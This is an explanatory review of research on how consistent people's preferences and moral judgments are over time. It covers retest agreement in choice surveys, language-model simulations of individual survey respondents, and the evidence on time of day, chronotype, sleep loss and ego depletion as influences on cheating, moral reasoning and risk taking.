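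In the wind-farm study, people made the same choice both times in 58.7% of cases. Chance would have produced about 33.8%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38 (0.249 ÷ 0.662). Liebe and colleagues also review three choice experiments about health and social care, in which people chose between only two options and repeated 76% to 87% of their choices over periods of up to four months. In one of these, 82% agreement gave a kappa of 0.64. The environmental choices were less stable even after correcting for chance, perhaps because the waits were longer or because people seldom think about what a wind farm's height is worth to them.

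### Steady averages, unsteady people

In the wind-farm study, every card included a free option that let developers build as cheaply as possible. Of 860 choices, 118 moved from the free option to a paid one between the two years and 96 moved the other way. Together these make up a quarter of all choices, which seems to contradict Liebe and colleagues' statement that people rarely changed their minds about whether to pay for restrictions. But because the two flows nearly cancelled out, the share of choices for the free option only fell from 37% to 35%. Willingness to pay differed significantly between the two years for only one of the features that people were choosing between.

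Contingent valuation has produced steady averages too. Carson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Reliability of Estimates From Contingent Valuation*, asked what people would pay to protect Prince William Sound in Alaska from oil spills, and found that the date of the interview made no significant difference. For individuals, however, a review that Liebe and colleagues cite found test-retest correlations ranging from 0.30 to 0.95 over intervals of two weeks to three years, with no clear pattern. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* criticises this research for failing to isolate random error. A low correlation after three years might mean that people answer erratically, or that they have come to care more or less about the environment.

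But averages are not always steady. Among the 131 people who completed all three Swiss surveys, average willingness to pay, as estimated from their choices, fell from 103 francs a year to 77 after six months, then recovered to 87. Brouwer and colleagues conclude that values from choice experiments stay valid for only a fairly short time. But among all 304 people who took the six-month survey, the average rose from 106 francs to 141. Because the direction of the change depended on who was in the sample, the fall is weak evidence that the public as a whole had come to value clean water less.

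When people were asked directly for an amount, the average fell from 103 francs to 96 and then 84. Brouwer and colleagues count these values as stable because the differences were not statistically significant. That reading is generous, because a real fall of 18% could easily go undetected in a comparison of only 69 people.

### How well people match their own answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each person would. To measure how consistent the participants were, the researchers also had them answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.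 Some of these questions concern facts, such as whether the person has a supervisor at work, so answers to the opinion questions may be less consistent.

This self-agreement is the usual benchmark for a model of a person. A model that copied all of Ruth's answers from the first session would match only about 80% of her answers in the second, and it would be unfair to count the rest as the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The best simulation that had not trained on other participants' answers was right 72.8% of the time, which is 92% of the participants' own consistency of 79.5%. That 92% can sound more impressive than it is, because someone who knew nothing about the individuals and always guessed the group's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time and score 75%.

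Other work gives a similar figure for self-agreement. The Twin-2K-500 dataset, which Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that models of these people were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that the people matched themselves about 82% of the time. It also notes that a good score on this benchmark doesn't show how many real interviews a model could replace. The benchmark has still become a standard way to describe results, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes the interview-based simulations as reaching 85% of people's own consistency.

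A model can in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although self-agreement is often treated as a ceiling. Suppose Ruth answers yes-or-no questions and gives her usual answer to each question 88% of the time. Two of her answers to the same question will match with a probability of 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 88% of the time, because her answer varies but the prediction doesn't. If Ruth were instead certain about 60% of the questions and tossed a coin on the rest, she would match herself 80% of the time and no model could beat 80%. The ceiling therefore depends on how a person's inconsistency is spread across questions, which can't be determined from the overall rate of self-agreement.

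Park and colleagues also found a difference between how people describe themselves and how they act. Scores on a personality questionnaire had a retest correlation of 0.95. In five games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, people's choices moved by an average of 21% of the scale in two weeks. Guessing the group average for everyone would have been off by 28%, so a person's earlier choice was not a much better predictor. However, the retest correlation for the games was 0.90, which makes the same choices look much steadier.

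### A fixed value plus noise, or an answer made on the spot?

Most economists who analyse these choices use a random-utility model, which treats the appeal of an option as the sum of two parts:

appeal = stable value + random term

The person picks the option that appeals most at that moment. An option's appeal is the sum of a stable value, which is like a kidney patient's priority score, and a random term, which is new each time and covers everything the researcher can't observe. With the usual assumption about how the random terms are distributed, this model gives the same formula that turned the priority scores into probabilities. The formula extends easily to three options.

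On this view, some answers should change even when values don't. A person with stable values who picks one package 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time will repeat an earlier choice only 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). Liebe and colleagues therefore regard the share of identical choices as too strict a test of stable preferences. The model also explains why averages can hold steady while individual answers change, since random terms that push people in different directions cancel out in a large group.

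In the simplest form of the model, however, values are fixed and the noise is new each time, so people should repeat their answers as often after two years as after five minutes. Instead, the Swiss participants' agreement with their own answers fell from 80% to 63% and then to 59%. They may have remembered their answers within the first survey, or their values may have shifted later. Part of the "random" term may also last for an hour or a day, as tiredness or a bad mood would.

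The rival view is that people often have no stored value to report and construct one when asked. Few people have considered how many francs a year they would pay to keep traces of painkillers out of a river, so they use whatever cues the survey offers. In the last Swiss survey, half of the participants named an amount before making their six choices and half afterwards. Those who named an amount first offered 157 francs on average, and the others offered 95. This gap is larger than any change in the participants' average over two years. The amounts named after the choices also tended to follow the price of the last package the person had picked.

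Random noise that varies from one answer to the next doesn't easily explain such a gap, because the order of the questions pushed people's answers in one direction. The same difficulty arises when people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe this mismatch between choices and valuations as systematic. Economists can let the stable value in a random-utility model depend on how they ask the question, but then the person no longer holds that value independently of the survey.

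Bostonians' patience in one year predicted their patience in the next, so people clearly don't construct their answers entirely from scratch. But a high retest correlation is weaker evidence against construction than it seems, because retests normally repeat the same wording in the same order, and people who build their answers from the same cues may well give the same answer twice.

Some economists take the middle position that people have preferences but discover them through practice. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* distinguishes this from the view that preferences are constructed, and notes that both allow the situation to strongly influence what people say. If practice helped people discover what they wanted, their answers should become more consistent with repetition, and in the gambling experiment they did. But Spicer and colleagues found that the choices came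 no closer to maximising either the average payout or a standard measure of its value to the person. Instead, the choices increasingly fitted simple rules of thumb, so at least some participants may have become consistent by finding a quicker way to answer.

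## Do the hour of the day and lost sleep change moral judgment?

A random-utility model treats everything the researcher can't observe as chance, but some of it may have an ordinary cause, such as tiredness. Tiredness is easier to study than most causes because it follows a predictable daily pattern. The best-known finding is that people cheat more in the afternoon than in the morning, but this effect has mostly disappeared as more data have come in. The few studies of moral judgment itself suggest that people's choices in hard dilemmas change little between morning and late afternoon. Serious sleep loss may change how people reason about such dilemmas, though the evidence comes from small samples.

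### Why larks and owls should differ

*Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making* (Ingram, Ay and colleagues, 2016) describes two processes that set how alert people are. Pressure to sleep builds for as long as a person stays awake, while the body clock raises and lowers alertness in a daily rhythm. The clock runs earlier in morning people ("larks") than in evening people ("owls").

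In a simple model, alertness is the body clock's contribution minus the pressure to sleep. Over the day, both processes make larks less alert, while in owls they partly cancel out. For example, if the pressure to sleep rises by four points for everyone between nine in the morning and nine at night, a lark whose clock's contribution falls by three points ends the day seven points less alert. An owl whose clock's contribution rises by three points ends the day only one point less alert. If it rose by six, the owl would be two points more alert at night than in the morning.

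If honesty or careful judgment depends on alertness, morning people should do clearly worse in the evening, while evening people should change little or improve. If it depends only on how long people have been awake, everyone should do worse as the day goes on. Psychologists call better performance at a person's preferred time of day the synchrony effect. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) argue that it also occurs in everyday work, such as when a judge gives a verdict. However, *Chronotype and synchrony effects in human cognitive performance* (2025), a review of the research, reports that the effect can depend on age, task difficulty and even lighting. The clearest evidence came from older adults, in whom 10 of 12 studies found some sign of the effect, but many studies of honesty have tested students.

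Sleep pressure and the body clock combine in the same way during a night without sleep. Pressure keeps building, and the clock's push towards alertness is weakest in the small hours, so alertness should be worst then. By mid-morning that push is growing again, and a person who has been up all night may feel more alert at 10 a.m. than at 4 a.m., despite having been awake six hours longer.

### The morning morality experiments

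In *The Morning Morality Effect*, Kouchaki and Smith (2014) reasoned that an ordinary day uses up self-control, leaving people less able to resist temptation by the afternoon. Their reasoning applies the theory of ego depletion, which has since been challenged. They tested the prediction in four experiments that each gave people a chance to earn a little more by being dishonest.

In the first two experiments, students saw 100 squares for a second each and reported which side of a diagonal line had more dots. They earned five cents for answering "right" and half a cent for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. In 34 of the squares the left side clearly had more dots, so Kouchaki and Smith counted answering "right" on those squares as cheating. In the third experiment, adults recruited online could send a partner a truthful message and earn 25 cents, or send a lie and earn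 50. In the fourth, people reported how many number puzzles they had solved, and ten of the puzzles had no solution.

| Experiment | People analysed | Measure of dishonesty | Morning | Afternoon | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | False "right" answers, out of 34 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 62 | False "right" answers, out of 34 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 102 | Share who lied to their partner | 43% | 65% | 0.5 |
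| 4 | 48 | Impossible puzzles "solved", out of 10 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Kouchaki and Smith also looked for evidence of the cause. In the second experiment, students completed word fragments that could become either "moral" or "coral", or either "ethical" or "effects". Students tested in the afternoon formed an average of 0.23 moral words, compared with 0.65 in the morning. In the third experiment, people tested in the afternoon reported more mental fatigue but about the same mood. They also preferred *People* magazine to *The New York Review of Books* more often (59% against 41%). Kouchaki and Smith took this as a sign of weaker self-control, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

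Students in the first two experiments chose their own sessions, so the less honest ones may have preferred the afternoon. Kouchaki and Smith dealt with this in the last two by assigning the hour at random, but 27 of the 130 people assigned an hour in the third experiment dropped out, as did 20 of the 70 in the fourth. If different kinds of people dropped out of the morning and afternoon groups, the comparison is no longer fully random. In the fourth experiment, at least, people's scores on a questionnaire about excusing wrongdoing did not predict who finished.

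The experiments were also small, so publication bias could have exaggerated a modest effect. This seems to happen often in research on cheating. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 results from 99 articles and estimated that exact repetitions of the significant ones would succeed only 38% of the time. The articles reported significant results in 69% of their tests, but Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, were significant. These figures describe the field and don't show that any particular paper is wrong.

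### One hour, different people

In *The Morality of Larks and Owls*, Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) objected that an estimated 40% of people have more energy later in the day, so they should be at least as honest in the evening as in the morning.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Virtuous Rhythms* describes two experiments by Gunia and colleagues. In the first, volunteers solved problems for money in the morning and could inflate their scores. About one in five larks (morning people) cheated, compared with well over half of the owls (evening people). This fits the theory, but nobody took the test in the evening, so the result would also arise if owls cheated more at every hour. The second experiment is more informative because some people took part in the morning and others in the evening. Larks cheated more in the evening, and owls tended to cheat more in the morning. According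 to the BBC, the research involved almost 200 people, so some groups must have been small once participants were divided by experiment, chronotype and hour.

Ingram and colleagues tried to confirm the pattern with 72 students classified by questionnaire as larks or owls. The students did puzzles like those in Kouchaki and Smith's fourth experiment and reported their own results. Cheating was somewhat higher later in the day (2.5 versus 1.8), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also found no detectable difference in how time of day affected larks and owls.

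Ingram and colleagues then took hair follicles from participants three times, eight hours apart, and used the activity of two clock genes to estimate whether each person's body clock ran early or late. They classed 16 people as larks and 8 as owls. The larks cheated three times as much in the evening as in the morning, while the owls tended to cheat more in the morning. Ingram and colleagues conclude that the hour matters when researchers measure the body clock itself instead of asking people about their habits.

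That would be an important result, but eight owls are too few to establish it. Ingram and colleagues also ran four tests of whether the hour affected larks and owls differently, using two measures of chronotype and two tasks, one about cheating and the other about risk. Only one test was significant. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 19% of the time. The work was also not fully independent of the original, since Isaac Smith co-wrote both papers.

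Other good behaviour may not follow the same pattern. Solomon and Zeitzer (2019), in *The impact of chronotype on prosocial behavior*, asked 81 people at a Californian railway station how many questions of an 80-question survey they would answer as a favour. They expected people to be more generous near their preferred time of day, but people were less generous then. One of their suggestions is that people keep their most alert hours for their own thinking. Only five participants were evening types, so the study provides little evidence about that group, but its result counts against a general rule that people treat others best when they are most alert.

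### What the larger samples show

The largest body of evidence on cheating comes from a conference poster, *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior*. Jiang, Gong and colleagues first checked whether dishonesty was related to the time of day in four existing samples. On one task, the correlation in the smallest sample, of 72 students, was 0.27 in the expected direction. In the largest sample, of 1,720 people from the general community, the correlation was −0.04.

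They then ran two randomised experiments, with sessions either between 8 and 11 a.m. or between 3 and 6 p.m. Among 315 students who reported the result of a die roll, cheating was higher in the afternoon. Among 559 male prisoners who reported spotting differences between pictures, some of which were identical, cheating tended to be higher in the morning. One result was just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other just outside. The two groups also did different tasks, so the contrast may not be due to imprisonment.

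In a poster, Jiang and colleagues combined 32 samples totaling 6,792 people. The average effect was g = 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.136. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who cheat from 50% in the morning to about 52% in the afternoon. Even the top of the interval is only about a quarter of the smallest effect in Kouchaki and Smith's experiments. The poster leaves out much of the detail needed to judge how the samples were chosen and combined, but its conclusion fits what we would expect from publication bias.

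Larks and owls could still differ even though the average effect is small. Solomon and Zeitzer estimate that roughly 30% of people are larks, 20% are owls and 50% are in between. Suppose that by late in the day larks' cheating rose by half a standard deviation, owls' fell by as much and everyone else's stayed the same. The overall effect would be (0.3 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.05, almost exactly what Jiang and colleagues found. Their combined result is therefore strong evidence against a large effect on people in general, but weak evidence about chronotype. A better test would measure chronotype in several hundred people and then randomly assign the hour at which each is tested.

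### The same people at nine and at five

These experiments measured cheating, so none of them shows whether moral judgment changes with the time of day. Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*. They gave 60 Italian students moral problems at 9 a.m. and again at 5 p.m. At midday, 40 of the students napped and 20 stayed awake. Each session included twelve sacrificial dilemmas and eight everyday temptations, such as lying or stealing for personal advantage. The students said whether they would perform each act, then rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 7. The two sessions used different but comparable problems, and the researchers told students to expect an attention test in the afternoon so that they would not rehearse their answers.

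Students were about as willing to sacrifice one person in the afternoon as in the morning. In dilemmas that resemble diverting a runaway trolley, those who stayed awake chose the sacrifice 56% of the time in the morning and 53% in the afternoon. In dilemmas that resemble pushing someone off a footbridge, they chose it 12% and 9% of the time. The naps made no difference to these choices. But students rated the sacrifices as slightly less acceptable in the afternoon. Among those who stayed awake, ratings in the trolley-type dilemmas fell from 2.7 to 2.4.

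For the everyday temptations, by contrast, students' ratings of how acceptable the violations were did not change, but the share they said they would commit rose from about 38% to 48%, averaged across all students. Cellini and colleagues conclude that moral decisions did not change across the day, but that is true only of the sacrificial dilemmas.

In everyday situations, the students were less willing to behave well later in the day, although their standards stayed the same. This could be a morning morality effect, but the morning session always came first, so the order of the sessions might also explain it. Cellini and colleagues suggest that a small lie may have seemed trivial after a morning of dilemmas about killing. Practice could also explain why the students became harsher about sacrifices, since the dilemmas share a structure that becomes familiar. Testing half of the students in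 the afternoon first and then the next morning would have separated the effects of hour and order.

The study also did little to test the effect of tiredness. The students who stayed awake reported no more fatigue at five than at nine, and those who napped reported less. Their stable choices are good evidence that an ordinary day does not change students' answers to sacrificial dilemmas, but little evidence about how people answer when they are worn out.

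### Moral reasoning without enough sleep

Experiments on sleep loss produce more tiredness than a normal day does. Sunde, Harris and colleagues review the main ones in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (2024). In 2007 Killgore and colleagues kept people awake for 53 hours and found that they took longer to answer personal, emotionally charged dilemmas, but not other questions. In 2012 Tempesta and colleagues found no such slowing after a single night without sleep. Taking longer to answer doesn't mean that people changed their answers, though it may mean that the dilemmas had become harder for them.

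Participants in the two experiments lost different amounts of sleep, which is probably the main reason the results differ. The body clock may also have mattered, because Tempesta and colleagues tested people at ten in the morning, when it would have offset some of the pressure to sleep.

Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied moral reasoning rather than the speed of judgment. They gave the Defining Issues Test to military cadets who had slept about two and a half hours a night for five days. In this questionnaire, people read moral dilemmas and rate how important various considerations are in deciding each one. The scores measure how much weight they give to general principles of justice and fairness, to rules and social order, and to personal interest. The sleep-deprived cadets relied more on rules and less on principles.

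The cadets who had given the most weight to principles when rested showed the largest drop. Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone had slept well, because people selected for a very high score on one day probably owe some of it to noise and will tend to score lower on another. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that lack of sleep does the most damage to the most sophisticated reasoning.

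Sunde and colleagues used the same test under milder conditions. Thirty young adults worked two sets of simulated night shifts, four weeks apart, and took the test at 3:30 a.m. on the second night of each set. They took it again in the daytime, three days after their last shift. The average weight they gave to principles was 51 out of 100 by day and 46 at night. They gave more weight to rules at night (27, compared with 23 by day), and the weight they gave to personal interest hardly changed.

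Sunde and colleagues describe reasoning from principles as more mature, a ranking that comes from a theory of moral development. Someone who thinks rules deserve more respect could call the shift toward rules an improvement. The test rates people's reasons for a verdict, so their scores can change even if their verdicts don't.

The shift was also small compared with the ordinary variation in people's scores. After accounting for the difference between day and night, a person's score on a single test typically differed from their own average by about eight points. Lasting differences between people accounted for 69% of the remaining variance, close to the test-retest correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas. Who took the test would therefore predict the score much better than whether they took it at 3:30 a.m.

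One set of shifts took place in ordinary warm light and the other in bluish light, which tends to keep people alert. The drop was about seven points in warm light and four in bluish light. Only the drop in warm light was statistically significant, but scores under the two lights did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the bluish light helped. The order of the tests is a larger problem, as in the nap study, because everyone took the daytime test last, after completing the questionnaire twice at night. If scores tend to rise with practice, repetition explains some of the apparent effect of night work.

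### Risky choices at different hours

Researchers have much more data on preferences that raise no moral question. Bedder, Vaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Risk taking for potential losses but not gains*, used a smartphone game in which people made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50–50 gamble. Some choices offered only gains, some only losses, and the rest a mix of both. Of the 26,720 players, 2,599 played on two different days, usually at different hours.

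People gambled slightly more later in the day when they stood to lose. Among those who played twice, the correlation between the difference in hour and the difference in risk taking was 0.057. When they could only gain, there was no relationship. About half of these people played their later-hour game first, so the hour was not confounded with practice. A comparison of everyone's first game also showed slightly more risk taking later in the day for losses, with a correlation of 0.037.

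Bedder and colleagues explain the pattern with prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses. In this model, the pain of a loss does not grow in proportion to its size:

felt size of a loss = (points lost)^α

The exponent α averaged 0.82, so losing 80 points felt about 1.77 times as bad as losing 40. A 50% chance of losing 80 then felt only 0.88 times as bad as a certain loss of 40, so the gamble was the better option. If α fell to 0.75 in the evening, the gamble would feel 0.84 times as bad as the certain loss, making it more attractive. Bedder and colleagues estimated that α does fall during the day, but by much less than in this example.

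Correlations this small take a large sample to detect and matter little for any individual. A correlation of 0.057 means that the hour accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in how much people's risk taking changed between games. Bedder and colleagues also did not preregister a prediction about losses, did not measure chronotype, and rewarded people with points instead of money. The model's estimate of how randomly people chose did not change with the hour, so there was no sign that answers become more random in the evening.

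Sleep loss may affect choices differently than time of day does. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalysed earlier data with computational models and found that sleep-deprived people responded less to differences in value and chose more randomly. If so, tiredness would shrink the gaps between options and make reversals more common, rather than push everyone in one direction. For the controversial kidney patients, a typical score gap of 1.8 gave people an 86% chance of making their usual choice. If a bad night cut the gap by a fifth, the chance would fall to 81%. Two answers from a tired person to the same question would then differ 31% of the time, up from 24%, even if the average answer across a large group barely moved.

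In *Winning and Losing*, McElroy and Dickinson report one of the few experiments to control both sleep and the time of day. They had 149 people sleep about five and a half hours a night for one week and seven for another, in random order. After each week, the participants made choices about real money at either 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. The researchers chose the hour at random, so that it suited some people's chronotype and not others'.

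People's risk-taking scores were about 4% higher after the week of short sleep. In further analyses, a badly timed session also raised risk taking, but people who were both short of sleep and tested at a bad time did not take extra risks. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that lower alertness leads to more risk taking, since the two effects should then add up.

A comparison group of 30 people who slept normally throughout took about 9% fewer risks the second time because they had done the task before. Repetition therefore changed people's choices more than losing an hour and a half of sleep a night did. McElroy and Dickinson could allow for this because half of the people in their study had the short-sleep week first. Cellini and colleagues and Sunde and colleagues could not, because everyone in each study went through the times of day in the same order.

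### Did tired judges give longer sentences?

Every spring, clocks in most of the United States go forward by an hour and many people lose sleep. *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (Cho, Barnes and Guanara, 2017) examined federal court sentences from 1992 to 2003 to test whether judges punish more severely when they have lost sleep this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences* reports that prison terms were about 5% longer on the Monday after the change than on the Mondays before and after it, which would add three months to a five-year sentence. If the effect were real, it would show that a temporary state can change moral decisions with serious consequences, which no laboratory study can do.

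The idea behind the test is good, because judges don't choose when the clocks change. But the estimate depended heavily on the analysis. In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, Spamann (2018) found that Cho and colleagues had not used the statistical model they described in their article, and that the described model, which is better in theory, gave no significant effect. The effect also disappeared without the adjustments for differences between cases, as Cho and colleagues had reported in a note.

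Spamann also questioned what counts as harsh. A judge first decides whether to send someone to prison and then for how long. When Spamann took the first decision into account, the estimated effect became much smaller and was no longer significant. Spamann's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the critique, reported the opposite result on a measure of harshness that Cho and colleagues had not used.

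Spamann's new data are more persuasive than a reanalysis of old data, which can leave readers choosing between two defensible methods. Federal sentences from 2004 to 2016 were not detectably longer on the Monday after clocks went forward. This removes the main evidence that a single short night makes judges harsher. It does not show that exhausted judges sentence as rested ones do, because Cho and colleagues did not directly measure how much sleep any judge had lost, and judges who went to bed an hour earlier would have lost none.

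## Does mental effort change the choices people make afterwards?

People can also tire from concentrating hard, even when they haven't lost any sleep. Large replications found that a few minutes of self-control had almost no effect on a person's self-control in the next task, although many psychologists used to believe it weakened it. Half an hour or more of demanding work does seem to make people perform worse afterwards, and a full day of it may make them less patient. None of the main experiments measured moral judgments, so they are only indirect evidence about choices like Ruth's.

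### A resource that runs out, or a cost that rises

The morning morality experiments were based on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that earlier effort uses up. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the theory in 1998. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls noticing that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both.

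The rival account involves no such resource. Concentrating has a downside that grows the longer a person keeps at it, so tired people become less willing to make an effort rather than less able. In one version, which *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* summarises, the downside of a task is that it keeps the mind from doing other things.

Performance alone can't decide between the two accounts, because both now predict that tired people will do worse than rested people without a reward and about as well with one. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which tired participants performed as well as rested ones once they had an incentive. Baumeister's original theory had trouble explaining such results, since a reward can make effort worthwhile but can't restore willpower that has run out. He revised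 the theory in response, proposing that tired people conserve their remaining willpower but will use it for a good enough reason.

### The two-task experiment

In most tests of ego depletion, researchers randomly assign people to a first task that either does or doesn't demand self-control, then give everyone the same second task. If the effects of effort carry over, the people who had the demanding task should do worse on the second one.

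*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports a test run in 36 laboratories. Each laboratory used one of two versions, built from tasks that experts in the field had suggested. In the first version, participants spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them followed the same rule, while the other half crossed out only some of the e's, depending on whether there was a vowel nearby. Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the figures were impossible to trace this way, and the researchers recorded how long people kept trying and how many sheets they used.

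In the second version, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, and half of them had to avoid every word containing an "a" or an "n". They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

These outcomes are quite different from moral judgments or stated preferences. Someone who gives up on an impossible puzzle may have run out of self-control or reasonably concluded that it can't be solved.

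### How the effect shrank

The first major meta-analysis, published in 2010, combined 198 comparisons and estimated the effect at d = 0.62. With an effect that large, the average person in the effortful group would do worse than about 73% of the other group. But according to *Cognitive Reserve?*, the meta-analysis did not report a test for publication bias. Carter and McCullough later reanalysed the same data and found strong signs of such bias. Their corrected estimates ranged from −0.10 to 0.25 (cited in Glöckner, 2016, *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*).

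Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so new data were more persuasive. Neuroskeptic reports in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* that 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on about 2,140 people in 2016 and found an effect of 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found an effect of 0.10.

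Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. They had excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, for reasons such as making too many errors on the letter task. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. By either estimate, the average person in the effortful group did worse than only 52% to 53% of the other group.

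The individual laboratories' results show how selective publication could have produced a literature full of successes. Of the 36 laboratories, 21 found a difference in the predicted direction, 13 in the opposite direction and two found none. Only one laboratory's result was statistically significant on its own, with an effect of 0.54. If each laboratory had worked alone and journals had printed only significant results, readers would have seen only that study, with an effect close to the 0.62 of the early meta-analysis.

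One of Baumeister's main arguments for ego depletion is that hundreds of published studies support it and almost none show the opposite, whereas chance would produce errors in both directions. But publication bias can hide studies that find the opposite effect, as well as those that find no effect. When most people in a field expect effort to weaken self-control, a study that finds the reverse is easy to dismiss as a failed experiment.

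### Were the tasks too short?

Defenders of ego depletion have mostly replied that the replications did not deplete anyone. Baumeister says that the 2016 project used a stripped-down, computerised procedure too brief to tire people, and that a later reanalysis by Junhua Dang found the predicted effect to the limited extent that participants had become depleted. The weakness of such a reanalysis is that, although random assignment makes the two groups comparable, the people who found the first task most draining may have differed from the rest to begin with and might have done worse on the second task anyway.

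The two versions in Vohs and colleagues' study allow a better test, because one felt much harder than the other. Writing without "a" or "n" raised people's ratings of difficulty and effort by 3.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for the letter task. If the effect depended on how hard people had worked, it should have been larger after the writing task. It was 0.01 after the writing task and 0.12 after the letter task, though the difference was not significant.

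But hard tasks are not always tiring. Across both versions, the effortful tasks raised reported fatigue by only about 0.24 standard deviations. Vohs and colleagues found that the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, which fits the defenders' view. But participants reported their fatigue after the second task, so some may have said they were tired because they had just done badly.

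The best evidence for defenders of ego depletion comes from *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Instead of the usual few minutes of effort, participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look in the opposite direction from a flash on the screen. They then did a task that required them to respond to some signals but not others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, in laboratories and online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and varied little between samples.

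| Test | People | d |
|---|---|---|
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | about 2,140 | 0.04 |
| Dang, Barker and colleagues | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang, Xiao and colleagues | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Baumeister thinks this result settles the matter. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a critic of the theory who took part in the 2021 replication, finds the new evidence convincing. But he argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that an effect that takes half an hour of hard work to produce is ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory was about acts of self-control that last a few minutes, and the new result does not support the many older studies that relied on such short tasks.

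Inzlicht is right that impaired performance after 40 minutes of work does not show that five minutes of work changes how people shop, take risks or treat others. Researchers would have to retest each of those claims with longer tasks. Inzlicht estimates that a study would need about 320 people to detect an effect of the size Dang and colleagues found.

Tiring people out doesn't always impair their performance afterwards. Mlynski and colleagues gave 172 people either a series of difficult tasks or some videos and an easy task. They measured effort through systolic blood pressure, which rises when the heart works harder. The difficult tasks raised both blood pressure and reported depletion, yet all four groups did about equally well on a Stroop task afterwards, whether or not they could earn up to €4 extra. People tried harder when money was at stake, but their earlier work made no difference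 to their effort. The result counts against Baumeister's claim that null results are rare when people are really depleted. But with only about 43 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.3.

### Effort as the price of information

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses rational inattention, a theory from economics, to predict how fatigue affects choices. In this theory, learning about the options helps people choose well but takes effort, so they learn only as much as seems worthwhile. Learning takes more effort when people are tired, so they look into each case less and rely more on what they would usually choose.

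In the theory, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

prior probability × e^(value ÷ cost of information)

The prior probability is how likely the person is to choose the option before looking at the details of the case. Dividing each of these quantities by their total converts them to probabilities.

Suppose Ruth usually gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. Before she reads about two patients, she has a 0.7 chance of choosing the one who has waited longer and a 0.3 chance of choosing the other. By her own standards, the other patient is the better choice by 1 unit of value. If we set the value of choosing the longer-waiting patient at 0, that patient's quantity is always 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7. The other patient's quantity depends on how hard it is for Ruth to think.

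| Cost of information | Default | Better option | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.3 × e² = 2.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.49 | 0.41 |

As the difficulty of thinking rises from 0.5 to 2, Ruth goes from usually choosing the patient she would favour on reflection to usually choosing the default, even though her values have not changed. The default becomes the more likely choice once the difficulty passes about 1.2. If thinking became impossibly difficult, the chance of her choosing the better option would fall back to 0.30. For simplicity, the example holds the prior probabilities fixed. In the full theory they would change too, because someone who expects to learn less would plan to rely on the default more often.

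The model predicts something different when Ruth has no default. If both priors are 0.5, her chance of choosing the better option falls from 0.88 to 0.73 to 0.62 at the same three costs, so she simply becomes less consistent, as people seem to after losing sleep. With equal priors and a cost of 1, the formula matches the one for the kidney patients' priority scores.

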